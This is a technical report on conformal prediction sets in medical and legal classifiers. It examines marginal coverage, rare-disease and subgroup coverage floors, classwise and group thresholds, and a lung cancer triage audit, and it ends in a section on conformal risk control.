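# Conformal Prediction Sets as Safety Guarantees in Medical and Legal Classifiers: The Validation and Monitoring They Need

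## What does a conformal prediction set promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical procedure that turns a classifier's single answer into a set of possible answers. The user picks an error level, α (alpha). If α is 0.10 and one assumption about the data holds, the sets contain the correct answer in at least 90% of cases on average.

A classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions ordinarily returns one label, such as "benign mole", perhaps with a score of 0.55. With conformal prediction, it instead returns a prediction set, which contains every label the procedure cannot rule out for that photograph, such as "melanoma or benign mole". Researchers have proposed such sets for diagnosis and triage in medicine, and for probation and case assessment in law, often citing a 90% guarantee as a reason to trust the system. Whether the guarantee justifies that trust depends on what the 90%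 is a percentage of.

### The case for prediction sets

A neural network usually expresses its confidence as softmax scores, numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 across the labels. They look like probabilities, but the way the network computes them doesn't ensure that answers with a score of 0.55 are correct 55% of the time. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a telehealth doctor who judges photographs of skin conditions with a model's help and has little time for each. Without a prediction set, the diagnoses the doctor considers may depend on which cases came in recently, whereas a short list that includes melanoma makes the doctor consider it.

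Doctors already think in lists when they make a differential diagnosis, the set of conditions that could explain what they see. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* that prediction sets suit this habit. In their example, the model's top answer is basal cell carcinoma, with a score of 0.51, and the set at α = 0.10 adds squamous cell carcinoma and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. They interviewed four clinicians from a large hospital system. One, a radiologist with 15 years' experience, wanted a few plain categories: "Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%." The sample is tiny and the question was about AI output in general, so I take this as little more than a wish for simpler displays.

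Conformal prediction also appeals to developers because it needs only the model's outputs, so a hospital can apply it to a commercial product whose manufacturer keeps the model closed. Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, describe it as a framework that works with any AI system and keeps the error rate below a level fixed in advance. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, stress the advantage that developers don't have to assume the data follow a bell curve or any other named distribution. Harder cases also tend to get larger prediction sets, so the size of a set indicates uncertainty.

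The freedom from assumptions is valuable. In *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, Gammerman and Vovk (2008) tested two methods that predict a range for a number, giving both a badly wrong assumption about the artificial data. The Bayesian method's 90% ranges contained the true value only about 15% of the time. The conformal ranges became wider but still contained it at their stated rate.

### Origins

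Conformal prediction originated at Royal Holloway, University of London, in the late 1990s. In *Learning by Transduction*, which first appeared in 1998, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013) attached a measure of confidence to each prediction of a support vector machine, a type of classifier. Their new algorithm made five mistakes in 100 when telling a handwritten 2 from a 7, while the ordinary support vector machine made one, so they kept its predictions and added the confidence measure.

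Vovk had been a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) write that the idea of scoring how strange a case looks grew out of work on random sequences in Kolmogorov's tradition. Early versions of conformal prediction retrained the model for every candidate label of every new case, which takes a great deal of computation for a large neural network. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced split conformal prediction, now the most widely used version, which trains the model once.

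### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The developer trains the model and then leaves it unchanged. Next comes a calibration set: n labelled cases that played no part in the training. For each of them the developer computes a score,

score = 1 − (probability the model gave to the true label).

A score is near 0 when the model gave the right answer a lot of weight and near 1 when it gave it almost none. The developer sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold, where the brackets mean "round up". A new patient's true label is unknown, so the procedure scores each possible label and keeps every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

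Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and α = 0.10. The rank is 20 × 0.90 = 18. Let the sorted scores, invented for this example, be 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.29, 0.34, 0.40, 0.47, 0.55, 0.61, 0.68 and 0.83. The 18th is 0.68, so a label enters the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.32. Two new patients arrive:

| | Benign mole | Melanoma | Seborrheic keratosis | Prediction set |
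|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient, probability | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.07 | |
| First patient, score | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.93 | benign mole, melanoma |
| Second patient, probability | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 | |
| Second patient, score | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.97 | benign mole |

The second patient's set is a singleton, meaning it has exactly one label, but the model still gave melanoma a 6% probability. A doctor who took that figure at face value might well want a closer look, though people often treat a singleton as a confident answer. The set excludes melanoma because the threshold depends only on the ranking of past scores and doesn't account for the harm of missing a cancer.

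### Why the guarantee holds

We add the second patient's score for the true label to the 19 calibration scores. We can't compute this twentieth score yet because we don't know the true label, but the proof only requires that the score exists. For now, we assume that no two scores are equal.

The set contains the true label exactly when the new score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score ranks among the lowest 18 of the 20 scores, because a score ranked 19th or 20th has at least 18 calibration scores below it. If shuffling the 20 cases would not change their joint probability distribution, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks. The chance that it ranks among the lowest 18, and so that the set contains the true label, is then 18/20, or 90%.

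The same argument gives a probability of k/(n+1) for any n and α, where k is the rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Because k is rounded up, this probability is at least 1−α, and it exceeds 1−α by less than 1/(n+1). Ties between scores can only raise the probability. If k is larger than n, no calibration score has that rank, so the procedure returns every label. With 19 calibration cases, this happens for any α below 0.05. A 99% guarantee with informative sets requires at least 99 calibration cases.

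The "+1" in the formula stands for the new patient and is easy to leave out. *CutisAI* (2026), which describes a skin-cancer screening system, uses the same score and states the same theorem, but with the plain 1−α quantile of the calibration scores. With 20 calibration cases, the plain 90% quantile is the 18th score, and the coverage would be 18/21, about 86%. With thousands of cases, the difference hardly matters.

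The shuffling assumption, called exchangeability, is used only once in the proof, to show that all ranks are equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy it. So do patients picked at random, without replacement, from one hospital's register, although these draws are not strictly independent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain why calibrating on the training cases would invalidate the argument. A model tends to fit the cases it has learned from, so their scores are too low, which makes the threshold too low. The assumption also covers images and labels jointly, so a new camera or a clinic where melanoma is more common can violate it. Bellotti and Zhao add that the code must have no errors, and they advise developers to measure coverage on real data anyway.

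### An average over cases

The proof guarantees marginal coverage, meaning the average share of cases in the population whose prediction set contains the true label. The average is taken over random draws of both the calibration set and the patient. Gammerman and Vovk wrote that it "would be an exaggeration" to speak of controlling the number of errors on this basis, since the theorem assumes new training data for every new test case. A hospital calibrates once and keeps the threshold, so its actual coverage also depends on chance in that one sample. Gammerman and Vovk proved a stronger result for a setting in which the true label arrives after every prediction, but they questioned how practical that setting was.

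Applied papers often treat average coverage as a statement about one person. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025), a study of skin lesions, describes the method as giving an uncertainty bound for each individual, useful for personalised healthcare. Even Bellotti and Zhao, who know the theory well, say that a 95% set containing diseases B and D means their imaginary patient has B or D with 95% probability. Hullman and colleagues rightly list this as a common misreading. Suppose that 80% of lesions are easy and their sets always contain the true label, while 20% are hard and their sets contain it half the time. Overall coverage is 80% + 10% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee, but coverage for hard lesions is only 50%. The hard lesions may well be those of a rare disease or a particular group of patients.

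### What the size of a set means

The proof doesn't assume that the model is accurate, so the coverage guarantee holds even for a useless model. Suppose a broken classifier gives each of the three skin labels a probability of one third for every photograph. Every calibration score is then two thirds, and so is the threshold, so every patient's set contains all three labels and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets become random samples of the labels, large enough to reach the target coverage. Even a procedure that ignored the photographs, and gave nine in ten patients all three labels and the tenth an empty set, would have 90% coverage.

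In a clinic, listing every possible diagnosis for every patient delays care for someone with a melanoma, because doctors either refer everyone to a specialist or learn to ignore the lists. Gammerman and Vovk called the worst that can happen to conformal predictions "useless (but at least harmless)", which was fair in a simulation, where nobody acts on them. Because uninformative sets do harm in practice, Bellotti and Zhao judge a conformal predictor by its average set size. Coverage is fixed in advance, so a better model produces smaller sets.

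The set's size also depends on α. Gammerman and Vovk describe a patient with acute abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses. At 90% confidence the set contains only dyspepsia, the true diagnosis. At 95% it also contains cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder. At 99% it contains five diagnoses, including appendicitis and pancreatitis. Only the confidence level changes, so a single diagnosis at 90% does not rule out the other diagnoses.

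An empty set means that no label met the threshold, and it always counts as a miss. Gammerman and Vovk read it as a warning that the case is unusual. With the score used here, it can also mean that the model spreads its probability across several labels. If α in the skin example were 0.20, the rank would be 16, the threshold would be 0.55, and a label would need a probability of at least 0.45. A lesion with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would then get an empty set, although it is the most ambiguous of the three patients' lesions. More doubt does not give a larger set in this case. Some versions of the method avoid this by always including at least the most probable label.

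With only two labels, set size is even less informative. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) compares two hypothetical systems, both with 90% coverage. In the first, 80% of patients get a correct singleton, 10% get both labels and 10% get a wrong singleton. In the second, 90% get both labels and 10% get a wrong singleton. Singletons are therefore right eight times in nine in the first system and never in the second. The second system is extreme, but the coverage theorem does not exclude it.

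### From coverage to safety

In this report, a safety guarantee is a claim that harm from using the system stays below a stated limit. For example, it might claim that of every 1,000 people with melanoma who use a screening service, no more than five go home without a doctor having examined the lesion. Marginal coverage concerns whether the prediction set contains the true label. Supporting the claim about melanoma patients requires at least five more things.

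1. The right cases. The limit concerns people with melanoma, and the average runs over everyone. If 3% of patients have melanoma, an error level of 10% leaves room for every one of their sets to miss it. *CutisAI* presents its method as especially helpful for uncommon or unusual lesions, but the theorem it cites contains nothing specific to them.
2. The right label. "True" means true according to the reference standard, the method by which someone established the label, such as a biopsy or an expert panel. If the panel mistook some melanomas for moles, a set can contain the recorded label and still omit the disease.
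3. The right action. A set does no harm until someone attaches a rule to it: release the patient without review, flag the case as urgent, or defer to ordinary review. One of the clinicians whom Lu and colleagues interviewed imagined an emergency department where an algorithm picks out patients who are almost certainly normal, and the doctor discharges them after a quick look without waiting for the radiologist. The safety of that rule depends on how often the patients it picks are in fact ill, and coverage does not fix that number.
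4. A stable population. The patients, the equipment and the way doctors assign labels must stay close enough to the calibration cases for exchangeability to remain a fair description.
5. A competent reviewer. Where the set goes to a doctor, the outcome depends on what the doctor does with it. As Hullman and colleagues note, a set gives no indication of which of its members is more credible, so "melanoma or benign mole" leaves the choice between them to the reader.

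Early clinical research on the method included little about that reviewer. In *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, Vazquez and Facelli (2022) searched the literature and found 14 papers that used conformal prediction in clinical applications. They concluded that the method can give important insight into the accuracy of individual predictions, but that most of the studies were done without input from practising clinicians.

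## Does average coverage protect rare diseases and minority groups?

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a serious disease, and a conformal system returns a set containing only "healthy" for all of them. The set contains the true label for 950 patients, so the system meets a 95% coverage guarantee even though it misses every sick patient.

Something very close to this can happen without any error in the code. A model that learned from few sick patients tends to give "sick" a low probability even when it is the true label, so sick patients get high scores. Suppose a calibration set has the same proportions, with 950 healthy patients and 50 sick ones, and every sick patient scores higher than every healthy one. At α = 0.05, the threshold is the score at rank ⌈1,001 × 0.95⌉ = 951. The healthy patients fill the first 950 ranks, so the threshold is the lowest sick patient's score.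 A new sick patient's set includes "sick" only if the patient scores at or below that threshold, which happens once in 51 times.

### The lowest coverage the guarantee allows

Let π be the share of patients who have the disease, and let c be the class coverage, the share of those patients whose sets contain it. Sick patients whose sets miss the disease then make up π(1 − c) of all patients. The guarantee limits misses of every kind to α, so these misses can't exceed α either:

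π(1 − c) ≤ α, and therefore c ≥ 1 − α/π.

If the disease is no more common than the error level, this floor is zero.

| Share of patients with the disease | Floor at α = 0.10 | Floor at α = 0.05 | Floor at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same inequality holds for any group of people, such as an age band or an ethnic minority. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. Similarly, if 2% of the people a probation tool assesses go on to commit a serious violent offence, its prediction sets at α = 0.05 can omit that outcome for all of that 2%.

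A developer could lower α until the minimum coverage guaranteed for a rare disease is acceptable. To guarantee 95% coverage for a disease that 5% of patients have, α would have to be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. This requires at least 399 calibration cases, and the threshold then comes from the most extreme scores, so the prediction sets grow for all patients.

The floor is a worst case, but coverage can also differ greatly between classes in practice. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, ran the ordinary method on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 kinds of object. Overall coverage was 89.8% against a target of 90%, but it was 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs. ImageNet's classes are about equally common, so a class can have poor coverage just because its photographs are hard to classify.

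### Why no method can guarantee 95% for each patient

The 95% coverage figure is an average over patients, yet even specialists present it as a figure for one person. Jessica Hullman's *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* criticises a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that recommends conformal prediction for its "personalized measures of uncertainty". The mistake is easy to make because the procedure uses the patient's own photograph to build the set. But once the doctor knows that this patient is 22, or that the lesion bleeds, the relevant figure is coverage among patients like this one, which may be much lower than 95%.

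Patients would like a guarantee of 95% coverage among people with exactly the same features as them, whatever those features are. Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that no useful classifier can give this guarantee without further assumptions about the data. The proof builds on an argument by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman about predicting numbers. Without such assumptions, a method with this guarantee has to include each possible label, right or wrong, with a probability of at least 95% for practically every patient. With 114 possible skin conditions, the average set would contain at least 108.

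The reason is that photographs hardly ever repeat, so the calibration set contains nobody with exactly this patient's features. Two populations could be identical except that in the second, every lesion that looks almost exactly like this patient's is a melanoma. If such lesions are rare enough, calibration sets from the two populations are indistinguishable, and the method must treat the patient the same way in both. In the second population, it has to include melanoma 95% of the time to meet the guarantee. It must therefore do so in the first, even if nobody there with such a lesion has melanoma. The same argument applies to every other label.

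The theorem doesn't apply where the same exact feature values recur. For example, a questionnaire with four yes-or-no questions has only 16 possible combinations of answers, so a developer with enough data could calibrate on each one separately.

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee for predictions of numbers, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however the group is defined. They proved that no method can achieve this essentially better than ordinary conformal prediction run at 99.5%, which again means lowering α and accepting wider prediction intervals. Conformal methods can still protect groups that someone names in advance. Hullman warns against overlooking this and dismissing every conformal method because the simplest one guarantees only average coverage.

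### Separate thresholds for each diagnosis

In classwise conformal prediction, the developer groups the calibration cases by true label and computes a threshold from each group. The procedure doesn't need to know a new patient's diagnosis, because it compares each candidate label's score with that label's threshold. If the patient has melanoma, their melanoma score is exchangeable with those of the melanoma cases in the calibration set, so the ranking argument applies within that class. Class coverage is therefore at least 1 − α for every diagnosis, however rare.

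In the earlier example, the model gave a patient a 91% probability of a benign mole and 6% of melanoma. Melanoma's score of 0.94 was above the 0.68 threshold shared by all labels, so the set excluded it. If melanomas often score that high and have their own threshold of 0.95, the set includes melanoma. The developer can also choose a different α for each label, perhaps 0.01 for melanoma and 0.20 for a harmless growth. Vovk suggests this for problems where some errors do more harm than others.

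Setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis takes more data, because each diagnosis must have the minimum number of calibration cases. If a diagnosis has ⌈1/α⌉ − 2 or fewer cases, its threshold is infinite and every patient's prediction set includes it. This happens with 8 or fewer cases at α = 0.10, 18 or fewer at 0.05, and 98 or fewer at 0.01. For a disease that 3% of patients have, a hospital would need about 3,300 randomly chosen patients to find the 99 cases that a 99% guarantee requires.

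Having the minimum number of calibration cases for a class only makes the threshold finite. With ten cases at α = 0.10, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, and Ding and colleagues calculate an 11% chance that a hospital's actual coverage for that class is below 80%. With 100 cases, their formula gives a standard deviation in coverage of about three percentage points.

Some developers avoid infinite thresholds by using the largest calibration score instead. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, 2026) do this because a prediction that rules nothing out is useless to a clinician. The sets look informative, but the guarantee no longer holds. With n calibration cases, coverage is n/(n+1), so four cases give 80% even if the developer asked for 99%.

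Rare classes also enlarge the prediction sets for people outside those classes. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, measured this with a 90% coverage target on photographs of 1,081 plant species, many with only a few images. With one threshold for all species, sets held 1.57 species on average, but 421 species had coverage of 50% or less. Setting a separate threshold for each species left none with coverage that low, but raised the average set size to 780 species. Diagnoses have a similar distribution, with a few common diseases and many rare ones, and a list of 780 would be too long for a doctor to use.

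One of their compromises divides each probability by the label's frequency before scoring. In the skin example, a 6% probability of melanoma is twice the 3% of patients who have it. If moles make up 80% of cases, a 91% probability of a mole is only slightly above their frequency, so melanoma looks like the stronger candidate. On the plant data, this method raised the average set to only 2.57 species and cut the number of species with coverage of 50% or less to 180. It still formally guarantees only average coverage.

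Another compromise lets similar classes share their data. In the clustered method of Ding and colleagues, the developer uses part of the calibration set to cluster classes with similar score distributions, and the rest to compute one threshold per cluster. In their ImageNet test with 20 calibration cases per class, coverage missed the target by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 5.2 for a common threshold and 5.4 for separate ones. The sets held 2.7 labels on average, compared with 1.9 for a common threshold and 23 for separate ones. However, the guarantee applies to each cluster, and holds for a single class only to the extent that score distributions within the cluster agree. Classes with too few cases to place in any cluster get the common threshold, so clustering doesn't help the rarest diseases. Based on these experiments, the researchers advise using separate thresholds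 once the rarest class has about 100 cases. If most classes have fewer than ten, they see no alternative to the common threshold unless α is large.

### Separate thresholds for groups of patients

The same construction works for groups such as sexes or skin types. It is simpler for these groups because the clinic knows the patient's group on arrival and can apply that group's threshold to every label. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *With Malice Towards None* as equalized coverage, where each group gets the same coverage, for example 90%. If the model is worse for one group, that group gets less precise predictions, which the researchers see as a reason to collect more data on that group. Equal coverage may not lead doctors to treat the groups more equally.

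Equalized coverage doesn't protect the sick members of a group. A group's coverage is an average over its diagnoses, so the floor 1 − α/π applies again inside the group, with π as the share of its members who have the disease. According to *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023), equal coverage between groups is also generally incompatible with equal coverage between members of different groups who have the same true label. Suppose coverage is lower for melanoma than for moles, but the same for both sexes within each diagnosis. If melanoma is more common in men, men's overall coverage is lower.

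People also belong to several groups at once. Six skin types, three age bands and two sexes make 36 combinations, each of which needs its own calibration cases. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid splitting the data this way. Their method builds a patient's threshold from one term for each group the patient belongs to, and fits all the terms together. For every group on the list, coverage is at least 1 − α and at most

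1 − α + m/((n+1)π),

where m is the number of groups, n the number of calibration cases and π the group's share of the population. With 20 groups, 1,000 cases and a group that makes up 5% of patients, the last term is 0.40. The upper limit is then above 100%, so that group's sets may be far larger than they need to be. With 10,000 cases, the term falls to 0.04.

These groups are defined using only what the clinic knows before diagnosis. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to groups that combine features with the true label, such as melanoma on dark skin. Its bound on the error in coverage is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, so it is ten times as large for a group of 1% as for a group of 10%.

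The Alzheimer's study by Zhong, Wang and colleagues measured coverage in different groups of real patients. It predicted ranges for future test results and brain measurements, so it didn't test classifiers, but the thresholds work the same way. The researchers used data from two cohorts, of 400 and 658 people, and chose the high-risk groups before looking at coverage. With the same threshold for everyone, coverage in groups with high genetic risk or severe symptoms was 6.1 percentage points below target on average. For groups defined by sex, age, education and race, the average shortfall was zero, although coverage for people over 80 was about five points below target. An audit of demographic groups alone could have missed the larger shortfall in the high-risk groups.

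Separate thresholds sometimes lowered coverage. In the first cohort, with a 90% target, coverage for people with two copies of the risk gene APOE4 fell from 87% to 56%, because each round of the experiment had only about 73 calibration cases across all groups. Pooling cases from different rounds, with the common threshold as a minimum, raised coverage to 91%. According to the abstract, population-level ranges failed high-risk groups in 57 of 68 combinations. That count probably includes failures of either method, because the failure rates in the body of the paper are 44% for the common threshold and 71% for separate ones.

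### Skin tone, age and sex in dermatology

Lu and colleagues tested equalized coverage on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs from two dermatology atlases. The photographs show 114 skin conditions, 11 of which the team treated as malignant, and most are labeled with a skin type from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). The team trained an image classifier five times from different starting points and compared two conformal methods, testing each with a single threshold for all skin types and with a separate threshold for each. Their index of disparity is the sum of the differences between every pair of skin types.

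| | Common threshold | Threshold per skin type |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity in coverage, first method | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Disparity in coverage, second method | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Disparity in set size, first method | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Disparity in set size, second method | 3.6 | 9.1 |

These figures are for α = 0.10, where coverage was already fairly even across groups. Separate thresholds made it only slightly more even, and the paper gives no margin of error for the improvement. The disparity in set size more than doubled, with larger sets for skin types 1 and 6. At α = 0.50 the disparity in coverage fell more clearly, from 0.059 to 0.045 with the first method, but no clinic would accept sets that miss half the diagnoses. The researchers' conclusion that group thresholds describe differences in uncertainty better seems fair, but the results are weak evidence that the thresholds make care more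 equal.

Equal coverage across skin types can still leave malignant conditions poorly covered. In this collection, 15.4% of the photographs of skin type 1 and 9.6% of those of skin type 6 show a malignant condition. At α = 0.10, the guaranteed coverage of malignant conditions is therefore 35% for type 1 and zero for type 6. The collection has too few photographs of type 6 to set a separate threshold for each malignant condition within that skin type. Type 6 makes up only about 4% of the collection, with some 64 malignant photographs, or about six per condition. Even if none of them were used for training, that is below the minimum of nine needed for each threshold.

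Actual coverage was much higher than the floor. For every skin type, the sets contained the right condition in roughly 85% or more of malignant cases. The sets were also very inclusive. Among people without a malignancy, at most about a fifth had a set with none of the 11 malignant conditions.

The second dermatology study, *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, appeared in December 2025. It used Google's Derm Foundation, a large model that turns photographs of skin into lists of numbers, and trained small classifiers on its output. One dataset had 23,254 images in eight classes, mostly from white patients, and the other had 12,209 images in 12 classes from patients in South Korea. Each dataset had one common threshold, with a target of 80% coverage.

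To assess fairness, the researchers reported "A2 accuracy" instead of coverage by group. This is the share of cases in which the true label is among the two most probable labels in the set, so coverage can't be lower. In the first dataset, A2 accuracy was between 80% and 100% for every class, across three age bands and both sexes, which is consistent with the target. In the second, it ranged from about 70% to 90%, so some classes may have fallen short. The second dataset has no records of age or sex. The comparison between ethnic groups is harder to interpret because the two datasets also differ in their diagnoses and in how doctors took the pictures.

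Small numbers limit even the favourable result. The rarest class in the first dataset, a harmless growth called dermatofibroma, has 239 images. A fifth went into the test set, or about eight for each combination of age band and sex. The calibration set would contain about 15 dermatofibroma images, enough for a separate threshold at the study's 80% target but too few at 95%, which requires at least 19.

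### Groups that nobody named

For a group that isn't on the developer's list, the only guarantee is the lower bound on coverage, 1 − α/π, which is zero for most minorities at the usual error levels. The list therefore has to include every diagnosis or outcome that would do serious harm if a prediction set missed it. The Alzheimer's results are a reason to add disease severity to the usual demographic groups and to check combinations of groups. With a 90% target and the same threshold for everyone, coverage was 64% for people who carried APOE4 and had severe symptoms.

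Someone also has to record which group each person belongs to, both in the calibration set and in the clinic. This can be difficult for sensitive attributes such as ethnicity, and incomplete records are also a risk. In the collection Lu and colleagues used, photographs without a recorded skin type had the highest share of malignant conditions, 18.1%.

In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) train a model to group patients whose scores have similar distributions, and adjust each patient's scores accordingly. In their experiments, this narrowed the gaps in coverage between groups without the large prediction sets that other methods produced. But their finite-sample guarantee covers only the average over all patients. They also prove that coverage would be equal in every group if the model had learned each patient's score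 distribution exactly, but a hospital can't check that for a group it hasn't identified.

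## What happens to the errors when a set triggers an action?

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier with two labels, "healthy" and "sick", on 1,000 patients at α = 0.05. The prediction sets contain the true label for exactly 950 patients, and no set is empty. For 400 patients the set contains both labels, so it must include the true one. All 50 errors therefore occur among the 600 patients whose sets contain a single label, an error rate of 8.3%. A doctor who treats each single-label set as 95% certain would expect about 30 of the 600 to be wrong, when 50 are.

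Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, prove the general formula for two labels. A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so

error rate among singletons = (α − share of empty sets) / share of singletons.

A hospital can estimate the singleton error rate before it learns any true labels, because it only has to count the sets. The formula is exact when the true label arrives after every prediction and the system learns from it. If a hospital calibrates only once, its overall error rate is somewhat above or below α, and the singleton error rate shifts with it. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues criticise earlier papers for leaving this out.

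Lowering α reduces the errors but can leave few singletons to act on. In one test on a dataset of 1,055 chemicals, no value of α gave singletons for more than about 40% of cases.

*A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) uses the electrical activity of the uterus to predict preterm birth. Coverage was close to its 90% target, with 72.7% of the sets holding both labels and 27.3% holding one. There were no empty sets, so all the errors were in singletons, and by the formula about 37% of singletons were wrong. The paper sensibly recommends reporting accuracy among singletons alongside coverage.

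The problem remains with more labels or a stricter α. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a drug-discovery dataset where over 30% of the compounds whose set contained only "active" were inactive, even though α was 0.01. They have the same worry about the pathology system of Olsson and colleagues, which asks for human intervention when a set is large and so implicitly approves the small ones. The coverage guarantee doesn't carry over to patients whose sets contain a single label, because the model's own output selected them.

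### Release, flag and defer

A healthy patient whose set contains only "sick" gets an unnecessary examination, while a sick patient whose set contains only "healthy" may not be examined at all. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two kinds of wrong singleton by assigning an action to each set. They call the outcome doctors want to catch the "event".

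- Release: the set contains only "no event", and the system clears the patient without review.
- Flag: the set contains only "event", and the patient gets urgent attention.
- Defer: the set contains both labels or neither, and the patient goes to ordinary review.

Their human-review rate includes flagged patients, since a flag also takes up a doctor's time. The event-release rate is the share of patients with the event whom the system releases. Suppose that 100 of the clinic's 1,000 patients are sick and that the sets lead to these actions:

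| | Healthy | Sick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 515 | 45 | 560 |
| Flagged | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Deferred | 380 | 20 | 400 |

Coverage is still 95%, with 50 misses among 600 singletons. Of the released patients, 92% are healthy, only slightly more than the 90% of all the clinic's patients who are healthy. The event-release rate is 45%.

### The lung cancer audit

Li and colleagues measured these rates on real patients with non-small-cell lung cancer, with death within 24 months as the event. They tested a clinical model, which used ordinary patient data, and a radiomics model, which used measurements from scans. Both models were trained on 420 patients, of whom 60% had died within 24 months, and then applied to a second group of 123, of whom 28 (23%) had died. Neither model was good at ranking patients by risk. In 69% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the clinical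 model assigned the higher risk to the one who died. The radiomics model did so in 62%.

Because deaths were much rarer in the second group, a developer would normally correct the predicted risks before using them. The audit did this by adding one constant to the log-odds of every prediction, chosen so that the average predicted risk matched the observed share of deaths. The correction, the conformal threshold and the final evaluation all need patients with known outcomes, and using the same patients twice would flatter the results. The researchers therefore divided the 123 patients at random into three disjoint subsets, with 31 for the correction, 31 for calibration and 61 for evaluation. They repeated the division 200 times and averaged the results. At α = 0.10 these were:

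| | Clinical model: reviewed | Clinical model: event-release rate | Radiomics model: reviewed | Radiomics model: event-release rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold, uncorrected | 100% | 0% | 47.8% | 41.1% |
| Common threshold, corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% | 47.8% | 41.0% |
| Separate thresholds | 95.6% | 1.7% | 98.0% | 1.9% |

After the correction, the clinical system released 39% of the patients who died, even though it did very well on the usual measures. Human review fell from 100% to 42.5%, while marginal coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. The released patients who died made up 8.9% of the whole group, and the sets missed the true label for 9.0% of the group, so nearly every miss was a death. In the worst 5% of the random splits, the system released at least 77% of the patients who died.

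A simple calculation gives a figure close to the 39%. With 31 calibration patients, the threshold is the third-highest score. On average, seven of the 31 died. After a correction that lowers everyone's predicted risk, patients who died tend to have the highest scores, because the model gave their true outcome a low probability. If the top three scores all belong to patients who died, a new patient who will die has a 3/8 (37.5%) chance of scoring above the threshold, in which case the set leaves out "death".

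The radiomics model released about 41% of the patients who died, with or without the correction, so the correction isn't always the cause of these errors. A shared threshold can release many patients who have the event whenever events are rare enough that missing them stays within the allowed error level.

Separate thresholds for deaths and survivors lowered the clinical model's event-release rate to 1.7%, but only by sending 95.6% of patients to review. At α = 0.10, a threshold for deaths requires at least nine deaths in the calibration subset, and 77% of random splits have fewer. In those splits, every set includes "death" and the system can't release anyone. Li and colleagues conclude that the data contain too few deaths to support a rule that releases many patients.

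The weak model probably matters as much. When the researchers enlarged the calibration subset to 61 patients, the chance that it contained too few deaths fell to 1%, but the review rate was still 85% and the event-release rate was 6.6%. More deaths in the calibration data would help place the threshold accurately but wouldn't improve the model's ranking of patients.

Two other methods did no better. Risk-controlling prediction sets, which are designed to keep errors below a limit with high probability, sent every patient to review. With the radiomics model, a conformal method that adjusts for a change in prevalence, provided its assumptions hold, released 84.5% of the patients who died.

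The audit was retrospective, and no patient went without review because of it. The researchers began with 211 patients and kept 123, excluding those with incomplete data and those with less than two years of follow-up and no recorded death. All 200 divisions reuse the same people, so they show how sensitive the results are to the division but don't count as independent replications. The effect sizes are specific to these models and patients, but the mechanism carries over to other systems because it follows from how a common threshold works.

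### Conformal risk control

If the event-release rate is what matters, a developer can calibrate the system on that rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, replace "the set misses the true label" with any loss that has a maximum, B, and can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. The developer picks the least cautious setting for which

(total loss on the calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

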